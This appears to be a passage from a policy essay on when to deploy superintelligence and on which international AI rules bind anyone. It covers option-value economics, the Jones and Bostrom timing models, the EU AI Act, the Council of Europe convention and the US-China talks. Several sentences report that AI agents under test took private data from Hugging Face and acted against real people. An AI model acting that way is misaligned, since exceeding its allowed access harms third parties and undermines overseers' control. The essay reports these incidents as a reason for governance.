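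The number of rivals matters as much as their recklessness. Six developers who each have an independent 30% chance of releasing give r = 0.88, although each of them will probably hold back. An agreement that cut r from 0.9 to 0.5 would raise the value of waiting from 26 to 50 and make caution the better choice for each country separately, though states might not keep it. If everyone shared the early gain of 10 no matter who released the system, waiting would never do worse than releasing, so the race in this example comes entirely from a small prize for going first.

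### When learning justifies a bigger first step

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result holds for yes-or-no choices, but many decisions about AI are matters of degree, such as how many computers to buy or how many hospitals should use a system. The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that for decisions of this kind, the prospect of learning more later can justify either a smaller or a larger first step.

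*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains his condition. Let J be the best value a decision-maker can still obtain after a first commitment of size x, given what they believe by then. The slope of J with respect to x is the value of one more unit of x. Better information cannot increase the best x if that slope is a concave function of the beliefs, and cannot decrease it if the slope is convex.

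In one of Epstein's examples, a firm buys machines before it knows the price its product will sell for, and hires workers after it finds out. If workers can easily do the machines' job, the firm should buy fewer machines while it waits to learn the price. If they cannot, it may do better to buy more, because a firm with too few machines could not profit from a high price. A health service choosing how much equipment to buy for medical AI faces much the same problem.

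Narain and colleagues think the real exceptions are special cases and probably unimportant in practice. They point out that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may still favour caution where the condition fails. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one exception, which arises when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. It also finds that the usual result holds if information is worth more to someone with more flexibility.

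Some early commitments in AI policy keep options open. A government that trains inspectors before it knows whether it will need them cannot get the money back, but without inspectors it could not act if it learned that a system was dangerous. It is therefore consistent to be cautious about releasing a system while preparing quickly to regulate it.

### Regulation has irreversible costs too

A rule can also have irreversible effects. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that the costs of a policy may be irreversible, as when people invest in equipment that has only one use. Economists often cite fishing fleets as an example. Charles Kolstad studied the same problem in climate policy in the 1990s. A government that makes power companies install expensive equipment cannot recover the money if warming turns out to be mild, so the prospect of learning more about warming may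 justify less regulation now. Acting and waiting therefore each close off some choices.

An AI treaty might require chip makers to redesign their products, or lead a company to disband a research team it could not easily rebuild. Investors may react before any rule exists. Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* explains that firms can usually delay an investment but cannot get their money back afterward, so they are especially sensitive to risk. If a government wants more investment, he suggests, a stable and credible policy may matter more than taxes or interest rates. Years of unclear threats to ban AI could therefore deter more investment than a clear rule would.

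In the example, waiting is worthwhile as long as such losses stay below 50. A one-year pause might also become a permanent ban, which is worth nothing, but waiting is still the better choice unless the chance of that exceeds 62.5%. These thresholds are only as reliable as the original 100 and 300, and someone who expects AI to cure most diseases would put the benefits far higher. But they are more useful for arguing about two-sided irreversibility than the observation that both choices have irreversible effects. People who oppose a rule on these grounds should say how large the lasting loss is and why a later government could not repeal the rule.

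### Catastrophes of unknown size

The example also assumes that everyone knows how bad the harm would be. Martin Weitzman, an economist who worked on climate change, argued that nobody knows this for the worst catastrophes. Suppose a disaster costing $1 billion has a 10% chance of happening, one costing $10 billion a 1% chance, one costing $100 billion a 0.1% chance, and so on. Each size adds the same $100 million to the expected loss, so the total keeps growing as we include larger disasters. Statisticians call this a fat tail. If each tenfold increase in size instead made a disaster a hundred times less likely, the largest ones would add almost nothing to the total.

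Weitzman argued that people have little experience of extreme events and so cannot rule out a fat tail. On certain assumptions, the expected loss is then infinite, and the result of a cost-benefit analysis depends mostly on where the analyst cuts off the tail. The economist William Nordhaus objected that those assumptions imply people would pay almost anything to avoid a minuscule risk, which they plainly wouldn't. For AI, extinction limits the loss if we count only people and what they own. The expected loss is then finite, but it still depends on a probability that nobody can measure and on how much humanity's future is worth.

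Weitzman's argument applies to more than one danger. Engineered diseases and asteroids might also have fat tails, and no government can spend everything it has on each of them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar objection to the precautionary principle, on which Druzin and colleagues base a duty to act against extinction. Few people disagree with the weak version, which states adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration and which says that uncertainty is no excuse for delay. The strong version says that people should not take a step until somebody has shown it to be safe. Sunstein replies that a person who applied this consistently could do nothing, because regulation and inaction have dangers as well. A government that delays an AI system might prevent a catastrophe, or it might delay a medicine. He thinks the strong version seems to give advice only because people notice some risks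 and forget others.

Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for irreversible harm, under which society pays extra to keep its options open. This is close to paying for quasi-option value, and it avoids paralysis because the payment has a limit. Most of the work is still in determining how much to pay, which several economists and philosophers have tried to do for AI.

### How slowly should an economy adopt AI?

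*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) comes closest to the reasoning of Arrow and Fisher. It models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and if it does, some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none will come.

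A sector should adopt the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their rates of improvement, α is how well the new one suits the sector, δ is the damage it would do there after a disaster, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming at all, λ is how fast it would arrive, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The term in brackets is what the sector would lose if it couldn't switch back.

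Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They assume that the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, that half of the sectors would be unable to switch back to the old technology, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls to about 8%. If the old technology grows by 2% a year, the optimal time to full adoption of the new one is about 40 years if the new one grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

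In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its capability, and because a short delay gives up little compared with a very large future benefit. In the version published in 2024, Acemoglu and Lensman show that this result reverses if the damage in a sector is smaller than what the technology produces there. Faster growth then justifies faster adoption. In both versions, firms adopt too early because each bears only part of the damage it might do.

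The 40- and 60-year figures should not guide policy, because they come from growth forecasts made in 2023 and a disaster probability that nobody measured. The model's assumption about learning matters more than these figures. It assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not they use the technology, so they lose no information by waiting. In July, by contrast, OpenAI found out what its agents would do by running them. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might teach people something or increase the risk, and that faster adoption could be right if regulation prevented misuse. Their model is about how widely firms use AI, so it does not cover a disaster that begins inside a laboratory.

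### How much risk of extinction is growth worth?

Extinction is worse than a sector getting stuck with a bad technology because it ends all output rather than reducing it. The Stanford economist Charles Jones models extinction risk in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year that people use it. They should keep using it until a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. Here g/δ is 10. A year of life in the United States is currently worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption, so under these assumptions people should still use AI. That multiple rises as people get richer, so at some point they should stop.

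In Jones's model, how long people should use AI depends on how much they enjoy extra wealth. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their well-being (log utility) and the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, they should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a yearly risk of 2%, they should stop at once. But if well-being has an upper limit, so that further wealth soon adds little, they should use AI for only four and a half years in Jones's middle case, with a 4% chance of extinction. Jones says the yearly risks are made up.

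His second model replaces those yearly figures with a single gamble that people can accept or refuse. The table shows the largest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth taking. A higher γ means extra wealth loses its appeal faster.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite wealth at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
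| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth is not worth an 8% risk. Longer life is different because extra years do not lose their value the way a third car does. If AI halved the death rate, people with a γ of 2 or 3 should accept a risk of more than one in four.

Caring more about the distant future pushes the acceptable risk to extremes. If people don't live longer, it falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy an endless future. If they do, it can exceed 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. A model that can support both conclusions is more useful for finding out what people disagree about than for choosing a policy.

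Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces the same danger either way, but in the second case the survivors can rebuild. He acknowledges that many people would think extinction worse, and that this would lower the acceptable risks. The second model does not let people wait, so it leaves out the quasi-option value. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until safety research has reduced the risk. Houlden (2024) extends *The A.I. Dilemma* to let people pause. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

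### What delay costs people who are alive now

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the strongest case that delaying superintelligence is itself deadly. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares our situation to that of a patient who needs risky heart surgery. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease will. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

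He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33%.

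Few people want to wait forever, so the more useful model is the one in which safety research reduces the risk over time. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is negative, people should launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

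| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk today is 20% | Best delay if the risk today is 50% | Risk at launch in the 50% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 50% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1% |

Delays are longest when progress is moderate, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. In the first row, people launch immediately despite a 50% chance of killing everyone. This result is hard to accept, but it follows from the assumption that they have little to gain by waiting and will die anyway.

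The model overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. Its constant death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average life expectancy, but implies that 2.5% of people die each year. The true share is lower because most people alive today are not old, and Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day puts it at about 0.75%. If one more year of research would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, people should launch now under the model's death rate but wait under the real one.

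Bostrom's later models make waiting more attractive in other ways. People should wait longer if they care less about the distant future, or if they would refuse a coin toss between dying and living twice as long. He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore advises moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. In one model, tests during that pause provide evidence about the risk, so people do better by deciding after each test than by fixing a launch date in advance. This is Arrow and Fisher's result again. Earlier, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He worried that selfish people who value their own survival would accept a higher risk.

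In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of existing people, so the largest omission is future generations. He says in a preface that he had planned to analyse the other view too, and that other important factors would affect the best date overall. The omission matters because if future generations count for even a little, a small reduction in the risk of extinction can justify a long delay.

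The surgery comparison is also weak because a patient agrees to the operation, and other people live on if it fails. With superintelligence, a few companies or governments would take the risk on behalf of everybody, including healthy young people who could wait for a safer launch. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, and he argues that giving priority to people who are worse off would make the best launch date earlier. That is a reason to take the interests of the worse off seriously, but it doesn't give anyone the right to risk everyone else's lives.

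In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. One reader who commented on the paper expects people to quote it in favour of acceleration anyway.

Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later ones, drive research into secret military programmes, or become permanent. He finds a pause relatively attractive if a leading developer uses up its lead on extra safety work, since that needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead today is only a few months, so a longer pause would require competitors to stop as well. For such a pause, he suggests that the United States and China might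 suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

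## What international rules for AI exist, and what do they oblige anyone to do?

No agreement between states now limits how powerful an AI model may become, so Bostrom's joint American and Chinese suspension of large training runs would be new. There is a treaty that has not come into force, a European law that also applies to companies elsewhere, and many declarations, forums and promises between leaders. How much each of these constrains anyone depends on whom it binds, what it requires, who checks compliance, and what happens if someone doesn't comply.

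### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI does not bind anyone yet. A government that signs a treaty signals that it intends to join, but it takes on the duties only after it ratifies, usually following a vote in parliament, and after enough others have ratified too. In late October 2026, the convention's register of parties showed that the European Union and 20 states had signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. China, India and Russia had not. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May at a meeting of ministers in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

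Five signatories must ratify the convention before it can take effect, and at least three of them must be member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it isn't a member state. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if four more governments had ratified on 5 December 2026, it would not have taken effect until 1 April 2027.

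The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius places duties on governments rather than companies. Each party must have laws or other measures that keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must have a way to identify, document and reduce the risks of AI systems, with testing before first use "where appropriate". It must also give people whose rights an AI system has violated a way to complain. Finally, each party must assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but it can meet this duty without imposing either.

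Governments have the most freedom under the convention in how they regulate private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. They must apply the convention to their own public authorities, but for companies they can either apply its principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, so its ratification probably adds little to what companies in Europe already had to do.

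The exemptions cover much of what worries supporters of global rules. National defence is outside the convention, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security. A government that automated its army so that no soldier could refuse an order would therefore be hard to challenge under the one treaty whose purpose is to protect democracy from AI. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. While OpenAI was testing its agents, they took private data from Hugging Face, so a lawyer could argue that the convention covers such tests. If that argument succeeded, the state concerned would need suitable measures in place, but the convention itself would still not oblige OpenAI to do anything.

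Parties to the convention mostly check their own compliance. Each one appoints its own independent overseers and sends a report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining. Governments that disagree about what the convention means must settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. There are no international inspectors or fines, and a party can leave about three months after giving notice.

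The drafters were writing a human-rights treaty, so it would be unfair to call the convention a failed attempt to control frontier AI. Someone who loses a welfare payment because of a faulty algorithm may well benefit from it. It is also a framework, which states can supplement with later agreements in the way Villalobos and Maas describe. But an amendment to the convention itself takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so any party could block one that limits training.

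### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the only binding law in force across many countries that deals directly with frontier models. Although it is a regional law, it applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer that does not want to follow the rules has to give up its European customers or make them wait, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024.

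The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give other businesses the information they need to build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that a model with 400 billion parameters can easily exceed.

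A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that line or of learning that it will. It must also

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave,
- assess and reduce the systemic risks,
- report serious incidents,
- protect the model against theft and other attacks.

These phrases are broad, but a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, written by independent experts, makes some of them more specific. For example, a developer that follows the code should report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

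The Commission's AI Office checks compliance. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the limit is €900 million. A fine that size would hurt, but a company that expected to win the race to superintelligence might accept it. A recall order is a stronger measure when the model is on the developer's own servers, but it is nearly useless once the weights have been published.

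The Act's bigger weakness is that its duties apply to models a company places on the EU market and generally leave out earlier research and testing. The notification rule helps a little, because the Commission can learn of a large model during training. But lawyers can argue over whether the Act covers a model that a company trains in California and uses only to help its own researchers. Recursive self-improvement would mostly involve models of this kind, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were research models. Neither the Act nor the Council of Europe's convention covers military and national-security uses.

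In 2026 the EU also delayed part of the law. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for systems such as software that screens job applicants moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay affects employers and manufacturers much more than frontier developers. Governments considering a similar law will notice that the EU postponed its main rules before they had begun to apply.

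### The United Nations

The UN has no comparable power over AI companies. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who write a yearly report on AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss such findings. The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it, and both bodies deal only with non-military AI. Despite these limits, the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the experts in February 2026, while 117 states voted in favour.

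The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel released a preliminary report there, which presented evidence of human-rights violations, increased harm to women and children, and erosion of democratic institutions, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, announced four initiatives: a child-safety pledge, a network to help countries build AI skills, a Global Fund for AI, and a scheme for transparency about AI's environmental impact. These initiatives may do some good, but none would have changed anything at OpenAI that month.

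One argument for the panel is that states can hardly agree on a limit while they disagree about the facts. The UN's climate panel could not order anyone to cut emissions either, but its first report in 1990 provided a basis for the climate convention of 1992. Hickok and colleagues make a weaker argument, that the UN is a leading force in AI governance and that governments are converging on an approach based on human rights. The American vote shows little sign of that convergence, and they work for an advocacy group that had itself proposed an international panel.

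The General Assembly has adopted resolutions stressing that international law applies to military AI, but these are recommendations. Guterres wants a legally binding ban on machines that can take lives without human involvement. Government experts have discussed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons for years under an existing weapons convention, but they work by consensus, so any state can block the result. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the countries present endorsed a declaration, and the United States and China did not.

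The UN Security Council could in theory impose duties on every state, because it can adopt binding decisions when it finds a threat to international peace. On 23 September 2026 it heard from the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face about the risks of AI. But the United States and China each have a veto, so the Council can act on frontier AI only in ways that both would accept.

### The summits and the safety institutes

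A separate series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to cooperate on the science but accepted no duties. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments, and governments agreed to work on identifying the level at which a model's risks become severe.

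The next two summits turned to other subjects. France called the Paris summit in February 2025 an "action" summit, and its declaration was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was about AI's "impact", especially on development. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, but it consisted largely of voluntary initiatives. At the same summit, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

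The summits kept their audience partly by dropping the question they were set up to address, but they were still useful. Bletchley led to an international scientific report on AI safety, and the summits gave several governments a reason to set up institutes that test frontier models, starting with the UK's AISI. In 2024, ten members formed a network of these institutes: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They run joint tests and compare methods. In December 2025 they removed the word "safety" from the network's name, and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

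The network has no authority over developers. UK AISI can test a frontier model before release because the company lets it, and a company that stopped cooperating would break no international rule. China is not a member, so its government would not automatically give weight to the network's findings. The network is useful for a future agreement because inspectors need tests that different countries trust, and writing them takes experience. In July, models that UK AISI was testing acted against real people, which suggests that even experienced testers are still learning how to test safely.

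### China's proposed organisation

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters there. He offered to share Chinese experience and products, particularly with poorer countries, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few nations and companies. He described the organization as a place to coordinate policy and spread technology, and did not present it as a body that would carry out inspections.

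A year later, at the same conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). Most of these partners have no frontier developers, so their membership in a Chinese-led body would restrain almost no one outside China who trains the most powerful models. But they do buy AI, and a body that wrote technical standards for them could influence which models they use, and on what terms, without any treaty that limits training.

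### The United States and China in 2026

American and Chinese companies lead in frontier AI, so an agreement between their two governments would matter more than any of the declarations above. In May 2026, after years of worsening relations, Trump visited Beijing. According to a Fudan University commentary (2026), he and Xi discussed AI and endorsed a "constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The commentary called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the newly announced channels for dialogue would achieve. The most concrete result was a board to discuss trade in "non-sensitive" goods, a category that excludes AI and advanced chips, as the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out.

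In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that US and Chinese officials would meet to discuss the risks of frontier models, in the first such dialogue under Trump. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead. The July attacks gave both governments a better reason to talk. At a meeting before Xi's visit to Washington, the US proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

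The US and Chinese presidents met in Washington in the last week of September. The White House published the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Stan (2026) quotes its main points in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to open a channel for communicating about "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue covers existing systems.

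China confirmed the main points. Its one-page statement also said the two countries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the contacts between officials as an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders.

Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, so both sides knew what they had to report. If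 American AI agents hijacked servers in Shanghai, the US government could decide for itself whether this was an "incident", and if it kept quiet, China would have no text to cite.

Governments also cannot report incidents they do not know about, so even a perfect hotline would have gone unused for most of the 54 days before OpenAI investigated its agents. A useful hotline therefore depends on national laws that require developers to look for such incidents and report them quickly. The EU has such a law, but an agreement between Washington and Beijing to share what they happen to learn would not create one.

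On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange their best methods for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also hoped to prevent misunderstandings and keep human judgement in command. Sharing test methods may be the most valuable part, since it could help each country find dangers at home even if neither trusts the other. But a good test for hacking ability also shows the other side what one's own models can do, and perhaps how to improve theirs.

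Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries (APEC). Three days earlier, the US government had tightened China's access to advanced chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the two leaders still held hands and hugged briefly, but that the disputes over chips and export controls stayed unresolved. According to the Chinese account, relayed in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the two sides promised an action plan for their relationship and more cooperation on AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that China's foreign ministry did not describe any specific safety mechanism.

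The next day, Bessent said in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Taken literally, the agreement Bessent described is much broader, as it would cover a drone choosing a target or software moving supplies to the front.

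But in the same interview he described the agreement as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version requires a person to take part in every decision, whereas this one would let a general order an attack and leave the rest to machines. Neither version defines "involved". An officer who has four seconds to approve a list of targets is involved but has little control. The countries have not published a text that settles these points or lets either of them check the other, and the account comes from one American official. The agreement is best regarded as a fragile political understanding until both governments put it in writing.

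Even so, the year's talks deserve to be taken seriously. In February neither country would join dozens of others in endorsing a declaration on military AI. By November, if Bessent is right, the two had reached an understanding with each other on part of the same subject. However, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that although both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, they also value AI for global competition, which makes drastic joint action very difficult. The presidents expect to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami, but the United States has asked that group not to govern AI.

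### What governments say they want

The American government accepts talks about AI's dangers but rejects global rules. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he also said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. After the September agreement, Kratsios wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and dismissed what he considered attempts to build "a globalist scheme of control". Part of the reason is competition. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", and a government that believes this will see a common limit mainly as help for whoever is behind.

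A government can consistently want a hotline and an exchange of test methods while refusing a treaty, because both leave each country free to build what it likes. But this position means that the four-step argument for global rules currently fails in Washington at the third step, because of unwillingness rather than technology.

China speaks much more favourably of international rules than the United States does. Xi called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards, said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control, and in Shenzhen urged China and the United States to prevent security risks together. China risks little by making these statements while the United States is certain to refuse. They would be more convincing if China said which of its models it would limit and what foreign inspectors could see. But we can't conclude that China is bluffing, since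 nobody has made it an offer that would test its sincerity.

The EU wants binding law and has passed the AI Act. Its declaration on the Council of Europe's AI convention presents the Act as the way it will fulfil an international duty. The convention's signatories, including the United States, also declared that they were convinced of the need for "a globally applicable legal framework" as a matter of priority. The United States signed in September 2024, under Biden, and the current government has not acted on the signature.

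Developing countries mostly ask for other things, such as access to the technology and help in building skills. The leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, India, South Africa and Ethiopia as well as China and Russia, put heavy emphasis on both in their 2025 statement on the global governance of AI, and wanted the United Nations at the centre. The UN expert report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) found that 118 countries had taken part in none of the seven prominent international AI initiatives it examined, so developing countries might feel left out.

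To these governments, a cap on frontier training could look like a way for rich countries to keep their lead. Supporters can answer that a pathogen or a runaway botnet would reach Nairobi too, and that poor countries would be least able to recover. Both points are sound, and together they suggest that a global agreement would need to offer access to AI in exchange for restraint. An agreement among only the countries that host frontier developers would need fewer signatures, but the people who bear much of the risk would have no say in it.

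### Binding duties and declarations

Only the EU's AI Act now combines a legal duty on frontier developers with an outside body that can punish a breach.

| Instrument or forum | Status in December 2026 | Who has to do what | Who checks, and what follows a breach | Does it reach frontier development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding duties** | | | | |
| EU AI Act | In force; high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Developers that sell in the EU must document models; above 10²⁵ FLOP they must also test them, reduce risks and report incidents | European Commission; fines of up to 3% of turnover, withdrawal or recall | Yes, for models headed for the EU market; doubtful for purely internal ones |
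| Council of Europe convention | Not in force; one ratification out of five | States that ratify must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Each state's own overseers, reports to the other parties; no penalty | Barely: defence is outside it, and so is most research |
| **Declarations, forums and proposals** | | | | |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Active since 2026 | No duties; experts report and governments talk | Nobody | No, except by informing governments |
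| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Under negotiation | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | No, only weapons |
| Summit declarations, Bletchley to New Delhi | Adopted, voluntary | States promise to cooperate | Nobody | Bletchley and Seoul discussed it; no limits |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Active | Members share methods and run joint tests | Nobody; companies give access voluntarily | Yes, through testing, but without authority |
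| World AI Cooperation Organization | Chinese proposal of 2025 | Would coordinate policy and share technology | No inspectorate in the proposal | Not as proposed |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed in September 2026 | Each side is to exchange views and alert the other to incidents, which remain undefined | Nobody | Indirectly, through shared testing methods |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Reported by Bessent in November 2026; no published text | Humans are to take part in military decisions, or at least in major ones | Nobody | No, only military use |

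## Can the world share ethical standards for AI, and can they bind anyone?

Most of what states have agreed about AI is soft law, and much of it consists of ethical principles. Governments and companies readily sign up to these principles, but it is unclear whether they interpret them the same way or would follow them when doing so goes against their interests.

### What the lists have in common

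In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. It isn't binding, but parts of it are specific. Under it, states should not use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour), and a person should make the final decision when the effects may be irreversible or hard to reverse. China accepted it. The United States had left UNESCO in 2018, so it did not have to take a position. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

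The OECD had already agreed on AI principles in May 2019, with American support. Under these principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights (including fairness and privacy), and be transparent, robust and safe, and the people who build or run it should be accountable. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, adopted principles drawn from the OECD's. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that might cause undue harm.

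In 2019, Anna Jobin and two colleagues at ETH Zurich collected 84 sets of AI guidelines from governments, companies and other organisations and counted how many included each principle. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency appeared in 73, fairness or justice in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

Counting how many guidelines mention a principle overstates their agreement, because Jobin and her colleagues found that the guidelines differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. Most guidelines also came from rich countries, and no African or South American country had issued any. The UNESCO text partly addresses this imbalance, because African and South American governments adopted it too.

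### Forty million decisions about a runaway car

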